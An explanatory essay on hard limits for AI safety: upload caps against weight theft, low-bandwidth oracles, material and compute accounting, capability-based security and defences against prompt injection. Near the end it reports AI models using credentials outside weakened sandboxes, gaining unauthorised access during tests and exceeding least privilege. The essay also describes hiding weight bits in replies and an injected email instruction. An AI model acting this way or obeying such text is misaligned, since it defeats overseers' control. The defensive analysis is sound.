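Capacity limits are much more promising when the secret is very large. A powerful model's weights, the numbers set during training, make up an enormous file, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Suppose the file is 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the connection to the outside world carries 1 megabit per second. Copying the file would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Sending a 10-kilobyte text, long enough for several pages of instructions, would take 0.08 seconds.

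Ryan Greenblatt proposed using this in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Most secrets, such as private emails or source code, are small enough to copy quickly, but weights are not. A company might therefore be able to limit the total data leaving its servers so strictly that a thief could not get the weights out even with complete control of the servers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, give the example of a single wire that can carry at most 100 gigabytes a day, whatever anyone does to the machine behind it.

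The three premises here are that the wire limits the supply of bits, that no calculation by the thief can recover the file from too few bits, and that a working copy requires a minimum number of them. The guard does not need to understand any of the traffic. But the limit applies only to the wire, so a thief can avoid it by carrying a disk out of the building.

The cap also cannot be lower than the amount of data that customers need to receive. Greenblatt writes that the approach makes sense only if a company's normal outflow is comparable in size to its model's weights, and considers this reasonably likely for a company's most capable model. Rinberg and colleagues propose compressing the text sent to customers, which would allow a lower cap.

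A thief might also hide pieces of the file in ordinary replies. A commenter on Greenblatt's post considered a leak of 128 bytes per user session and a file of 0.64 terabytes. The theft would take about 500 months at 10 million sessions a month, but about five months at a billion. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to reduce how much can be hidden, using a separate check to confirm that each reply is one the model would have produced when running correctly. A compromised server can then hide little else in the reply.

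A thief may also need less than the full file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that compressed weights are easier to steal because there is less to send. The paper models the chance that a theft succeeds as (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days the theft takes. With p at 5%, a theft that takes 93 days succeeds less than 1% of the time. Compressing the file to a tenth of its size cuts the theft to 9.3 days and raises the chance of success to about 62%. The necessity premise therefore has to be based on the smallest version of the model worth stealing.

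Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its report, the company called them preliminary and more experimental than its other security measures. Security systems can detect unusual traffic and block it. The company expected the limits eventually to become low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. It also said it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The measures were meant to satisfy a security standard that did not cover attacks by national governments or sophisticated insiders.

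The same method does not work for dangerous knowledge, because a dangerous reply can be the same length as a harmless one. To make a 10-kilobyte text take a day, a company would have to limit each user to slightly less than 1 bit per second, and every useful answer of that length would then take a day as well. Capping output works for protecting a model's weights because individual replies are tiny compared with the weight file.

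### Answers of a few bits

Some proposals would narrow the channel further. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, and a low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answers from a short list. If the list has 16 entries, each answer carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

Limiting the number of replies a model can choose from guarantees a cap on the information each reply conveys, which checking their meaning cannot do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a filter that judges a model's replies by their meaning. If the user might know a code that the filter does not, any innocent text could be a forbidden text in disguise. They prove that a filter that must also catch disguised texts has to permit everything or nothing. They suggest that restricting a model to a set of approved replies would reduce the risk but also make the model less useful.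 Even with a secret code, a choice among 16 replies conveys at most 4 bits. But 20,000 such replies can carry as much as a 10-kilobyte text, so the limit has to cover all the replies together.

A short list also lets people examine every possible outcome in advance. Suppose engineers check that each of 16 bridge designs is safe, then ask an oracle which to build. A malicious oracle could pick the most expensive design, but it could not make them build an unsafe one.

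The main objection is that one bit can settle a catastrophic decision. If the operators of a nuclear reactor ask whether it is safe to restart, or a general asks whether a missile warning is genuine, a wrong yes or no could kill thousands of people. The oracle does not have to supply the energy or the weapons, because they are already there. Any limit that lets the oracle answer at all permits a one-bit answer.

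Suppose an oracle can send 2ⁿ different messages, and let p be the probability of harm if the message is picked at random. Then p is the average of the probabilities of harm for the individual messages. Since none of these is negative, the largest is at most 2ⁿp. A malicious oracle can therefore make harm at most 2ⁿ times as likely as a random message would, so a limit on bits helps when 2ⁿp is small. Differential privacy gives a guarantee of the same form, with e^ε in place of 2ⁿ.

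For the reactor, n is 1. If restarting it would cause a disaster and the operators will do whatever the oracle advises, a random answer causes the disaster half the time. The bound is then 2 × 50%, or 100%, which gives no protection. For the bridges, p is 0, so the bound is 0. The bound is also low for a random 20-digit password. A thief has one chance in 10²⁰ of guessing it on the first attempt, and ten bits of help raise this to at most 1,024 in 10²⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷.

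So the limit is useful when a harm requires specific information that people would almost never guess. Deception often requires very little information. A chatbot that answers at random when tenants ask whether their flats are damp will give a false answer half the time, so limiting it to one bit doesn't prevent it from misleading all of them.

Help with a weapon is harder to classify, because the number of bits needed depends on who is asking. Someone who has narrowed a difficult step to 16 possibilities needs only 4 bits to identify the right one, while a novice might need many pages. According to Anthropic's report, experts it consulted expect AI to add to the risk mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. Its safeguards against weapons assistance are therefore not designed to block single facts that are already widely available. If the experts are right,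 a novice would get little help from an oracle limited to a few yes-or-no answers, but an ordinary chatbot sends thousands of bits in a single reply.

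## Limiting materials and compute

A novice with perfect instructions for a nuclear bomb still cannot build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials can't be copied the way instructions can, so governments can limit what people do with an AI system's advice by tracking them, without reading any of the advice.

### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. One of its main methods is material balance accounting. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

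material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a facility starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should end the year with 530 kg. If inspectors find only 528 kg, the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* calls the 2 kg difference "material unaccounted for". Someone may have stolen the plutonium, it may be stuck in the pipes, or a measurement may be wrong.

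The IAEA judges how serious a shortfall is using a unit called the significant quantity. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the agency's 2022 definition, which is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The figure includes unavoidable manufacturing losses, so it differs from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

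All three premises of the conservation argument hold for plutonium. The supply premise holds because inspectors can measure the stock and watch the gates. The other two follow from physics. Monotonicity holds because no chemical process turns another element into plutonium. Reactors do make it from uranium, so the accounts have to treat a reactor's output as a receipt, but reactors are large, hot and difficult to hide. Necessity holds because a nuclear explosion needs enough fissile material (atoms that can sustain a chain reaction), whatever the design. Highly enriched uranium can replace plutonium, so inspectors keep a separate account for it. As with the ban on ammonia, limiting one ingredient is enough if every method needs it.

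The exact amount needed is less certain. The Center for Public Integrity (2014), an investigative news organisation, reported that Japan's Rokkasho plant was meant to produce 8 metric tons of plutonium a year at full capacity. In theory, a country like Japan could make an estimated 2,600 weapons from this, each as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT. That is about 3.1 kg per weapon, compared with 8 kg in a significant quantity. If the estimate is right, a technically advanced country could make two bombs from less than one significant quantity.

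### The limits of measurement

If nobody has removed anything, conservation guarantees a true balance of zero, but inspectors have to rely on measurements. If these are off by 1%, a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without inspectors detecting it from the accounts. SRS Watch (2023) reports that Japan's power companies expect a lower output from Rokkasho, 6.6 tons a year, but 1% of that is still 66 kg.

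Detecting a theft reliably is harder still. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and inspectors will accept one false alarm in 20 years. They must then ignore any shortfall below 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. A theft would have to reach about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

More frequent accounts reduce the total error if the errors are random, because random errors partly cancel. Twelve monthly accounts, each covering 667 kg with an independent error of 1%, have a combined error of about 23 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every month, so the total error is 80 kg again. CNIC's *Data*, a Japanese group's review of the country's plutonium stocks in 2004, points out that a plant could lose less than one significant quantity each year and still lose more than one over several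 years.

This problem is old. According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, the United States had built a plant at Barnwell by the late 1970s that could process 5 tonnes of nuclear fuel a day. Even then, the amount of material and the quality of the measurements made it hard to meet the IAEA's detection goals. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras, which can show that someone opened a container even when the missing amount is too small to measure.

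### Materials that spread or multiply

Chemical weapons also require material in bulk, but many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, which a chemist can turn into mustard gas, is also an ingredient in some inks. Inspectors would have to track it through many factories, whereas plutonium passes through only a few guarded plants.

Accounting is least useful for biological weapons, because living things violate the monotonicity premise. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes becomes more than a million bacteria in ten hours. A thief could take a sample too small to weigh and grow as much as they wanted. By the earlier derivation about copying, if a microbe needs only cheap nutrients to copy itself, no additive monotone can score the microbe higher than the nutrients.

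This matters for AI because tasks like those in Hong and colleagues' trial, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, involve this kind of material. Controls on plutonium limit the harm any AI system could do by explaining bomb design. Tracking the quantity of a pathogen gives no such protection, so controls have to prevent people from obtaining even the first sample.

### Counting operations and chips

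Training an AI system also uses compute, which can be counted as the number of arithmetic operations performed. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

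Lawmakers have used this number to decide which models need special attention. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

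Under these laws, a company that crosses the compute threshold has duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but none of the laws limits how much compute it may use. A conservation argument would need an enforced cap.

Chips make that possible, at least in principle. An Nvidia H100, which many companies have used for training, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run might achieve 40% of that in practice, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Someone with 2,000 chips would need about four years. Software can't make a chip exceed its maximum speed, so compute satisfies the monotonicity premise as long as nobody adds chips.

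An inspector can keep accounts of chips in the same way as plutonium. If a company starts the year with 50,000 chips, buys 20,000 and scraps 5,000, it should have 65,000 left. Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a pipe, since each one can carry a serial number and the count has no measurement error. But unlike a kilogram of plutonium, a chip provides new operations every second, so an inspector also has to know what the chips have been used for.

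Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to find out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind). The proposal has three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which an inspector can retrieve later.
- The company keeps enough information about each training run to prove how the weights in a snapshot came about.
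- Inspectors monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 2,000 of them for a secret run. If inspectors pick 150 at random, the chance that they miss all 2,000 is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5%. This assumes that the snapshots are genuine, so the company must not be able to alter the software that saves them. Like the wire that limits the theft of a model's weights, the scheme covers only the equipment that inspectors know about.

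### The compute that an ability needs

A cap on compute could satisfy two of the premises fairly well, but the necessity premise is harder to satisfy. The compute needed for a particular ability falls as engineers learn better ways to train models, whereas physics fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

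Such an estimate gives a conservation argument an expiry date. Suppose an ability needs N operations today, the requirement halves every h months, and someone can afford C operations. That person can reach the ability after

h × log₂(N/C) months

If N is 10²⁶ and C is 10²⁴, log₂(N/C) is about 6.6. With h at eight months, the argument stops holding after about 53 months. The ends of the confidence interval for h give 33 and 93 months. If chips also became cheaper, C would grow and the argument would stop holding sooner.

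The rate may depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the improvement they could explain came from replacing an older design with transformers, which saves more compute as models grow. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than earlier estimates implied. The expiry date for a small dangerous model might therefore be later than the formula gives, but a regulator could not rely on this without knowing which improvements are still to come.

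Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for solving problems. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with the much bigger R1, it scored 72.6%, and the training needed far less computation.

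The bigger model acts as a catalyst, like the teacher in the earlier derivation, because giving the examples does not use it up. Training it took compute, but after that each new student requires little more. A cap on the student's developer therefore has to account for every teacher the developer could consult.

A developer can also use more compute when running a model and less when training it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model repeated attempts at fixing faults in real software. With one attempt per fault, the model fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one succeeded for 56% of them, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The method works well for software because automatic tests can identify a correct answer. It would help less with growing a virus, where each test takes days in a laboratory.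 A threshold based on training compute does not account for the number of attempts.

### When the weights are public

People who can download a model need no training compute. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long such models take to catch up with the best publicly available closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American downloadable model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

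An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to unfamiliar tasks.

These figures measure time, not compute, and the developer of an open model may have used as much compute for training as the company it was catching up with. But once the weights are released, everyone else needs only enough compute to run the model, which is much less than training requires. With a hundredfold margin in compute, the formula above gave more than four years before the argument expires, but it would expire after three months if someone released the weights of an equally capable model then.

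Like a cap on physical work, a cap on the compute used to run models would limit the number of answers but not their content. It would still allow a dangerous answer, because any one answer takes little compute. Suppose a model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 100 billion operations. An answer of 2,500 tokens, or several pages, then takes 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. One H100 chip at full speed could do that in a quarter of a second, although a large model needs several chips to fit in memory.

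Deception needs even less compute. A one-line program can tell every tenant "No, the flat is dry", and a tenant with a damp flat may believe it. Lying very persuasively, or keeping a long story consistent, probably does require a capable model. But deception in general doesn't require any particular amount of compute, so no cap on compute can rule it out.

### Thresholds as a reason for scrutiny

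A compute threshold can be useful without making anything impossible. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is currently the best way to choose which general-purpose models regulators should examine more closely. More compute tends to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins. Outsiders can check the figure, and developers can't easily evade the threshold without making the model less capable. Since large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies and most academic researchers.

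Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only as an initial filter. Once a model is above it, they think regulators should look at other evidence, such as tests of the model's capabilities, before deciding what the developer must do about the risks.

Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is more sceptical. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that performed worse than Llama 3 8B, a much smaller one from 2024. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and the Llama model about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many. Hooker recommends thresholds that change as the field develops and a risk score that includes measures besides compute.

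A single exception refutes a conservation argument, so her example would defeat one. It does less damage to a filter, as long as regulators have another way to catch what the filter misses. Under the AI Act, for instance, the European Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold.

A threshold is also more likely to catch the first model with a new ability than later models that match it. The first developer to reach an ability has usually used a lot of compute, while later developers can reach it with less by using better methods, distillation or downloaded weights. If regulators examine the first model promptly, they may learn what it can do a few months before anyone can download an equally capable model. That would give vaccine makers or software companies some time to prepare, but it would not stop the ability from spreading.

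### The energy needed to try every key

Physics does set one limit on computation that better engineering cannot remove. Under Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961, the minimum energy for erasing a bit is

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

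This is a tiny amount, but some computations have an enormous number of steps. For example, a message may be encrypted with a 256-bit symmetric key, a secret string of 256 bits that both encrypts and decrypts it. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. If a computer tries them all and erases one bit for each, it needs about 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the search would take its entire output for 2.8 × 10²² years, or two trillion times the present age of the universe. On average, the computer would find the right key halfway through, which only halves the total.

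This is the same kind of conservation argument as the one about the winch. The Sun limits the supply of energy, the law of entropy prevents the computer from reusing its waste heat, and Landauer's limit gives the minimum energy needed for each step. The conclusion holds however intelligent the AI system is, if it searches in this way on ordinary hardware. In principle, a reversible computer, which never erases anything, could avoid this minimum energy use. It would still need 2²⁵⁶ steps, which would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion steps a second.

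The argument does not show that finding the key requires such a search. A combination lock with 77 wheels of ten digits each has 10⁷⁷ settings, nearly as many as there are keys, and nobody could try them all. But if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can set the wheels one at a time and needs at most 770 tries. The clicks reduce the number of steps without changing the energy limit per step.

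Cryptographers already know a shortcut of this kind for quantum computers. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, would find a 256-bit key in about 2¹²⁸ steps. If each step erased one bit, the search would need only about 10¹⁸ joules, which is less than the world's energy use in a day. The time required still protects the key. The steps have to follow one another, so a quantum computer that took a billion steps a second would need about 10²² years. A much better algorithm could remove that protection too, and nobody has proved that none exists.

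### Step counts that turned out to be too high

Computer scientists often rely on unproved assumptions about how many steps a problem needs. In 2026, AI systems overturned a famous one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions can all be met at once. Each condition lists three statements, specifies true or false for each, and is met if at least one of them matches. With n statements in total, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to try. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0.

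In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is governed by

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The O stands for a constant multiple. As n grows, the ratio of the exponent to n approaches zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, found by an internal Claude model. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

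The improvement is extremely gradual. Suppose the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. For n = 2¹⁶, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so the exponent is n × 4/√16, which is n. The algorithm then does no better than trying every combination. The exponent is 0.75n for n = 2⁶⁴ and falls to 0.5n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶. The real constant may be different, but these figures show how an algorithm can refute the hypothesis without making any practical problem easier.

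The result also does not carry over to every hard problem. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the Traveling Salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Encryption presents the same obstacle. An attacker can write the search for a 256-bit key as a 3-SAT problem, but the translation needs thousands of variables to describe the cipher's internal steps. Even with the saving, solving this larger problem may take more work than trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys.

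The refutation matters more as evidence about assumptions. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note from two years earlier about why people believed certain problems had no faster algorithms. One reason was that many people had looked for them and failed. According to the note, this is not mathematical evidence. Their failure is still some reason to believe a problem is hard, but a weaker one now that AI systems can find methods people missed for decades.

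Cryptography relies on the same kind of evidence. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. The flaws are mathematical and existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

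The security expert Bruce Schneier had already guessed which algorithms were involved. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, noticed that official guidance told agencies to look for systems using certain elliptic curves, mathematical structures that computers use to agree on keys and sign messages. He later added that a reliable source had told him P-256, a widely used curve, was "broken". Cryptographers use this word for any algorithm that is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack it in practice. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance contains no claim that anyone has broken or weakened the algorithms it lists.

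The best publicly known attack on the P-256 curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, far fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ possibilities in a brute-force search for a 256-bit symmetric key. If Schneier's source is right, the true number for P-256 is lower still.

Neither the new algorithm for 3-SAT nor the weaknesses announced in December are reported to break 256-bit symmetric keys. The nearest result concerns AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, which scrambles data in repeated rounds. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. The attack does not affect systems in use. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the attacked version had a 128-bit key and seven rounds, whereas the full cipher with that key length has ten.

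NIST (2026) nevertheless considers it urgent for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections, because AI tools are improving quickly. Companies can try to slow the search for further weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI said that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks. OpenAI's researchers were told to stop working on cryptography, but Schneier expected this to help for only a few months, until open models caught up. Raschka's figure of 93 days is roughly consistent with this, but it compares open models with publicly available closed ones. The models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, so the delay could be longer.

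## Limiting permissions and departures from trusted behaviour

Encryption protects a file only until somebody finds a fast enough attack. On a single computer, the operating system can protect a file however many steps an attack takes, by giving the attacker's program no way to refer to the file. Computer scientists have designed systems on this principle since the 1960s, and the rule behind them is the closest thing in software to a conservation law.

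### Access that comes only from access

In capability-based security, a program can act on something only through a reference to it. A reference picks out an object, such as a file, a printer or another program, and carries the permission to use it. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, lists four ways a program can come to have a reference:

1. It has the reference when the system starts.
2. It creates the object.
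3. Its creator already has the reference and builds it in.
4. Another program, which already has references to both the object and the program, sends it a copy.

Miller sums this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose a spellchecker has references to a letter and a dictionary, a payroll program has references to a salary file and a bank connection, and no chain of references joins the two groups, whichever way the references point. The spellchecker can never reach the salary file, because a new object joins its creator's group, a new program starts with references only from its creator's group, and a program can introduce two others only if it is already connected to both. The separation between the groups is therefore an invariant, and its certificate is the list of references at the start. The proof still works if the spellchecker's author is malicious or the spellchecker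 is a neural network that nobody understands.

The conservation argument applies well here. The starting references are the supply, the four rules provide monotonicity, and necessity holds for any harm, such as deleting the salary file, that requires access to a particular object.

But the language or operating system has to enforce the rules. C++ doesn't, because it lets a program turn any number into a memory address and so make a reference it was never given. Java breaks the rules too, because its objects can communicate through shared variables without having references to each other. Miller also sets aside covert channels, such as one program slowing the processor in a pattern that another can time.

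The rules don't restrict knowledge either. Miller notes that any program that can work out a number can have it, "whether 7 or your private key". This matters for references between computers, which contain a secret number too long to guess. In Miller's design, somebody can read such a reference aloud over the telephone, and an eavesdropper who wrote it down would get the same access.

### Where the analogy fails

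A program that passes on a reference also keeps it. If a mail program gives the spellchecker a reference to a letter, both programs then have one, and the spellchecker can pass copies to a thousand others. The earlier derivation about copying shows that an additive monotone cannot give a freely copied reference a positive score. Unlike electric charge, access can therefore spread to any number of programs, but a program can only get it from one that already has it.

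Groups that are almost separate cause another difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, a program has permission to write to a computer's password file, and it writes whatever text a second program sends. The second program can therefore change the file without having permission to write to it. Miller uses "authority" to include these indirect effects as well as the actions a program has been permitted to take.

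An inspector can handle indirect effects by assuming the worst, that every program passes on everything it can. The inspector can then easily trace the chains of references and will never miss a danger, but will also reject many harmless arrangements. To accept more of them, the inspector has to know how some of the programs behave. Working out exactly what every program will eventually do is intractable. In the 1970s, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that, for some rules about changing permissions, no algorithm can work out which permissions a program might gain. Miller points out that people often misread this result as applying to every system, although researchers have shown that at least three systems avoid the problem.

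A capability system can withdraw access even after a reference has been copied, using a method David Redell described in 1974. According to Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, some analyses nevertheless claimed to prove that capability systems cannot revoke access. With Redell's method, the mail program gives the spellchecker a reference to a small forwarding program instead of to the letter. The forwarding program passes requests on to the letter until the mail program switches it off. After that, the spellchecker's reference and any copies of it no longer work. A forwarding program can also narrow access, for instance by passing on requests to read but not to write. It cannot take back anything the spellchecker has already read.

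### The confused deputy

A program can follow every permission rule and still use its permissions for the wrong person. Norm Hardy, a designer of capability systems, named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that charged for computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a folder where it kept usage statistics, and the folder also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user, who had no permission to write to the billing file, named it as the output file, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills.

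Capabilities solve this by making users supply a reference instead of a name, so a user who has no reference to the billing file cannot supply one. Miller makes a similar contrast between two ways of copying a file in Unix. The command cp receives two file names and relies on its permission to open any of the user's files, whereas cat can copy between two files that the user's shell has already opened for it.

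An AI agent that reads its user's email is also a deputy. A stranger's email cannot contain a reference to the user's files, but the agent has its own references and may follow instructions in the email to use them. This attack is called prompt injection. Supplying references does not prevent it, because the user had good reasons to give the agent those references. A designer can give the agent fewer references or control which text can influence how it uses them.

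### Least privilege outside the model

Li and Zhao favour the first approach and would use a permission check outside the model, like the one described earlier. The checking program would allow an action, narrow it, or ask a person.

There is evidence that models do not limit themselves to the least authority a task needs, even when nobody is attacking them. Frontier models stayed within that limit from start to finish on fewer than 15% of requests, partly because narrow tools take more effort to use. For example, a model must supply a folder's name to search one folder, but may not have to supply anything to search the whole account. A checker with the rule "this folder only" would block the broader tool, whatever the model's reason for choosing it.

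Such a checker guarantees that no action it lets through exceeds the grant, and this invariant holds however the model works. But somebody has to write the grant. A grant for "book a flight to Lisbon for under €200" might cover reading the calendar and paying an airline up to €200, but nobody could list in advance the actions needed to "sort out my finances". Li and Zhao count this as an open problem, along with how a grant should pass to further agents that an agent creates. Forwarding programs like Redell's partly solve the second problem, since an agent could give its helper a narrower reference and revoke that reference later.

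Asking a person to approve each action is an imperfect safeguard. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show how many harmful ones were approved. The permissions people grant also tend to expand over time. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, because this made developers more productive. A year earlier, it would have refused to grant that access.

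### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the second approach. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, explains, it divides the agent's work among three components:

- A planner, which is a language model that sees the user's request but not the retrieved text, writes a short program setting out the steps.
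- A reader, which is a language model without any tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and other sources.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, attaches labels to the extracted values, and checks written policies each time the plan uses a tool.

Suppose a tenant asks her AI agent to send a surveyor's report to her landlord, at the address in his latest email. The plan is to find the email, extract the address, find the report and send it. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a thief, the agent doesn't forward it, because the plan has no such step and the component that reads the email cannot send anything. The planner writes the same plan whatever the email contains, which is a form of noninterference.

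The hidden line could instead trick the reader into extracting the thief's address, and the plan would then send the report there. According to *CaMeLoT*, an injection can only alter the value of a variable. The policies have to handle that case. For example, a policy that reports may go only to the tenant's contacts would stop the message, unless the thief is one of them.

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the emails, files and web pages an agent uses for everyday tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a reduction of about a twelfth. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this reduction as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. It also reports that CaMeL was substantially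 more secure than three simpler defences: restricting the available tools, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's instructions. In tests for *ToolFence* (2026), however, CaMeL was significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

Better models won't fully remove this drawback. If the tenant asks the agent to do whatever is on the list her manager emailed, the planner has to read the list before it can write the steps, but then anyone who can edit the list can direct the agent.

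### When the boundary has a hole

An invariant about references is reliable only if the initial list of references is accurate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the open internet. The testers were wrong about what the models could reach at the start, but the rules for passing on access had not failed. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

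If the boundary around a model has a hole, safety depends on whether the model uses it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests in deliberately weakened sandboxes (a sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

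Merely reaching outside the sandbox is more common. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models did so in a fifth to a third of cases. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for a Chinese technology site, gives rates for the more serious behaviour of using what was outside without reasonable authorisation, which were 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced reaching outside by up to 96%.

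This is a large improvement, but an invariant would have to hold every time. At 3.1% per scenario, a model that met 100 similar, independent scenarios would have about a 96% chance of using something from outside at least once. Anthropic deliberately made these scenarios tempting, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. In a sandbox with no hole, the rate would be zero for every model, even one trying hard to get out.

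### Harms that need only the right to speak

Limits on permissions work best for harms that require an unusual permission. An agent that cannot make payments cannot empty a bank account directly. An agent can leak a private file only if it can both read the file and send information out, so removing either permission prevents the leak.

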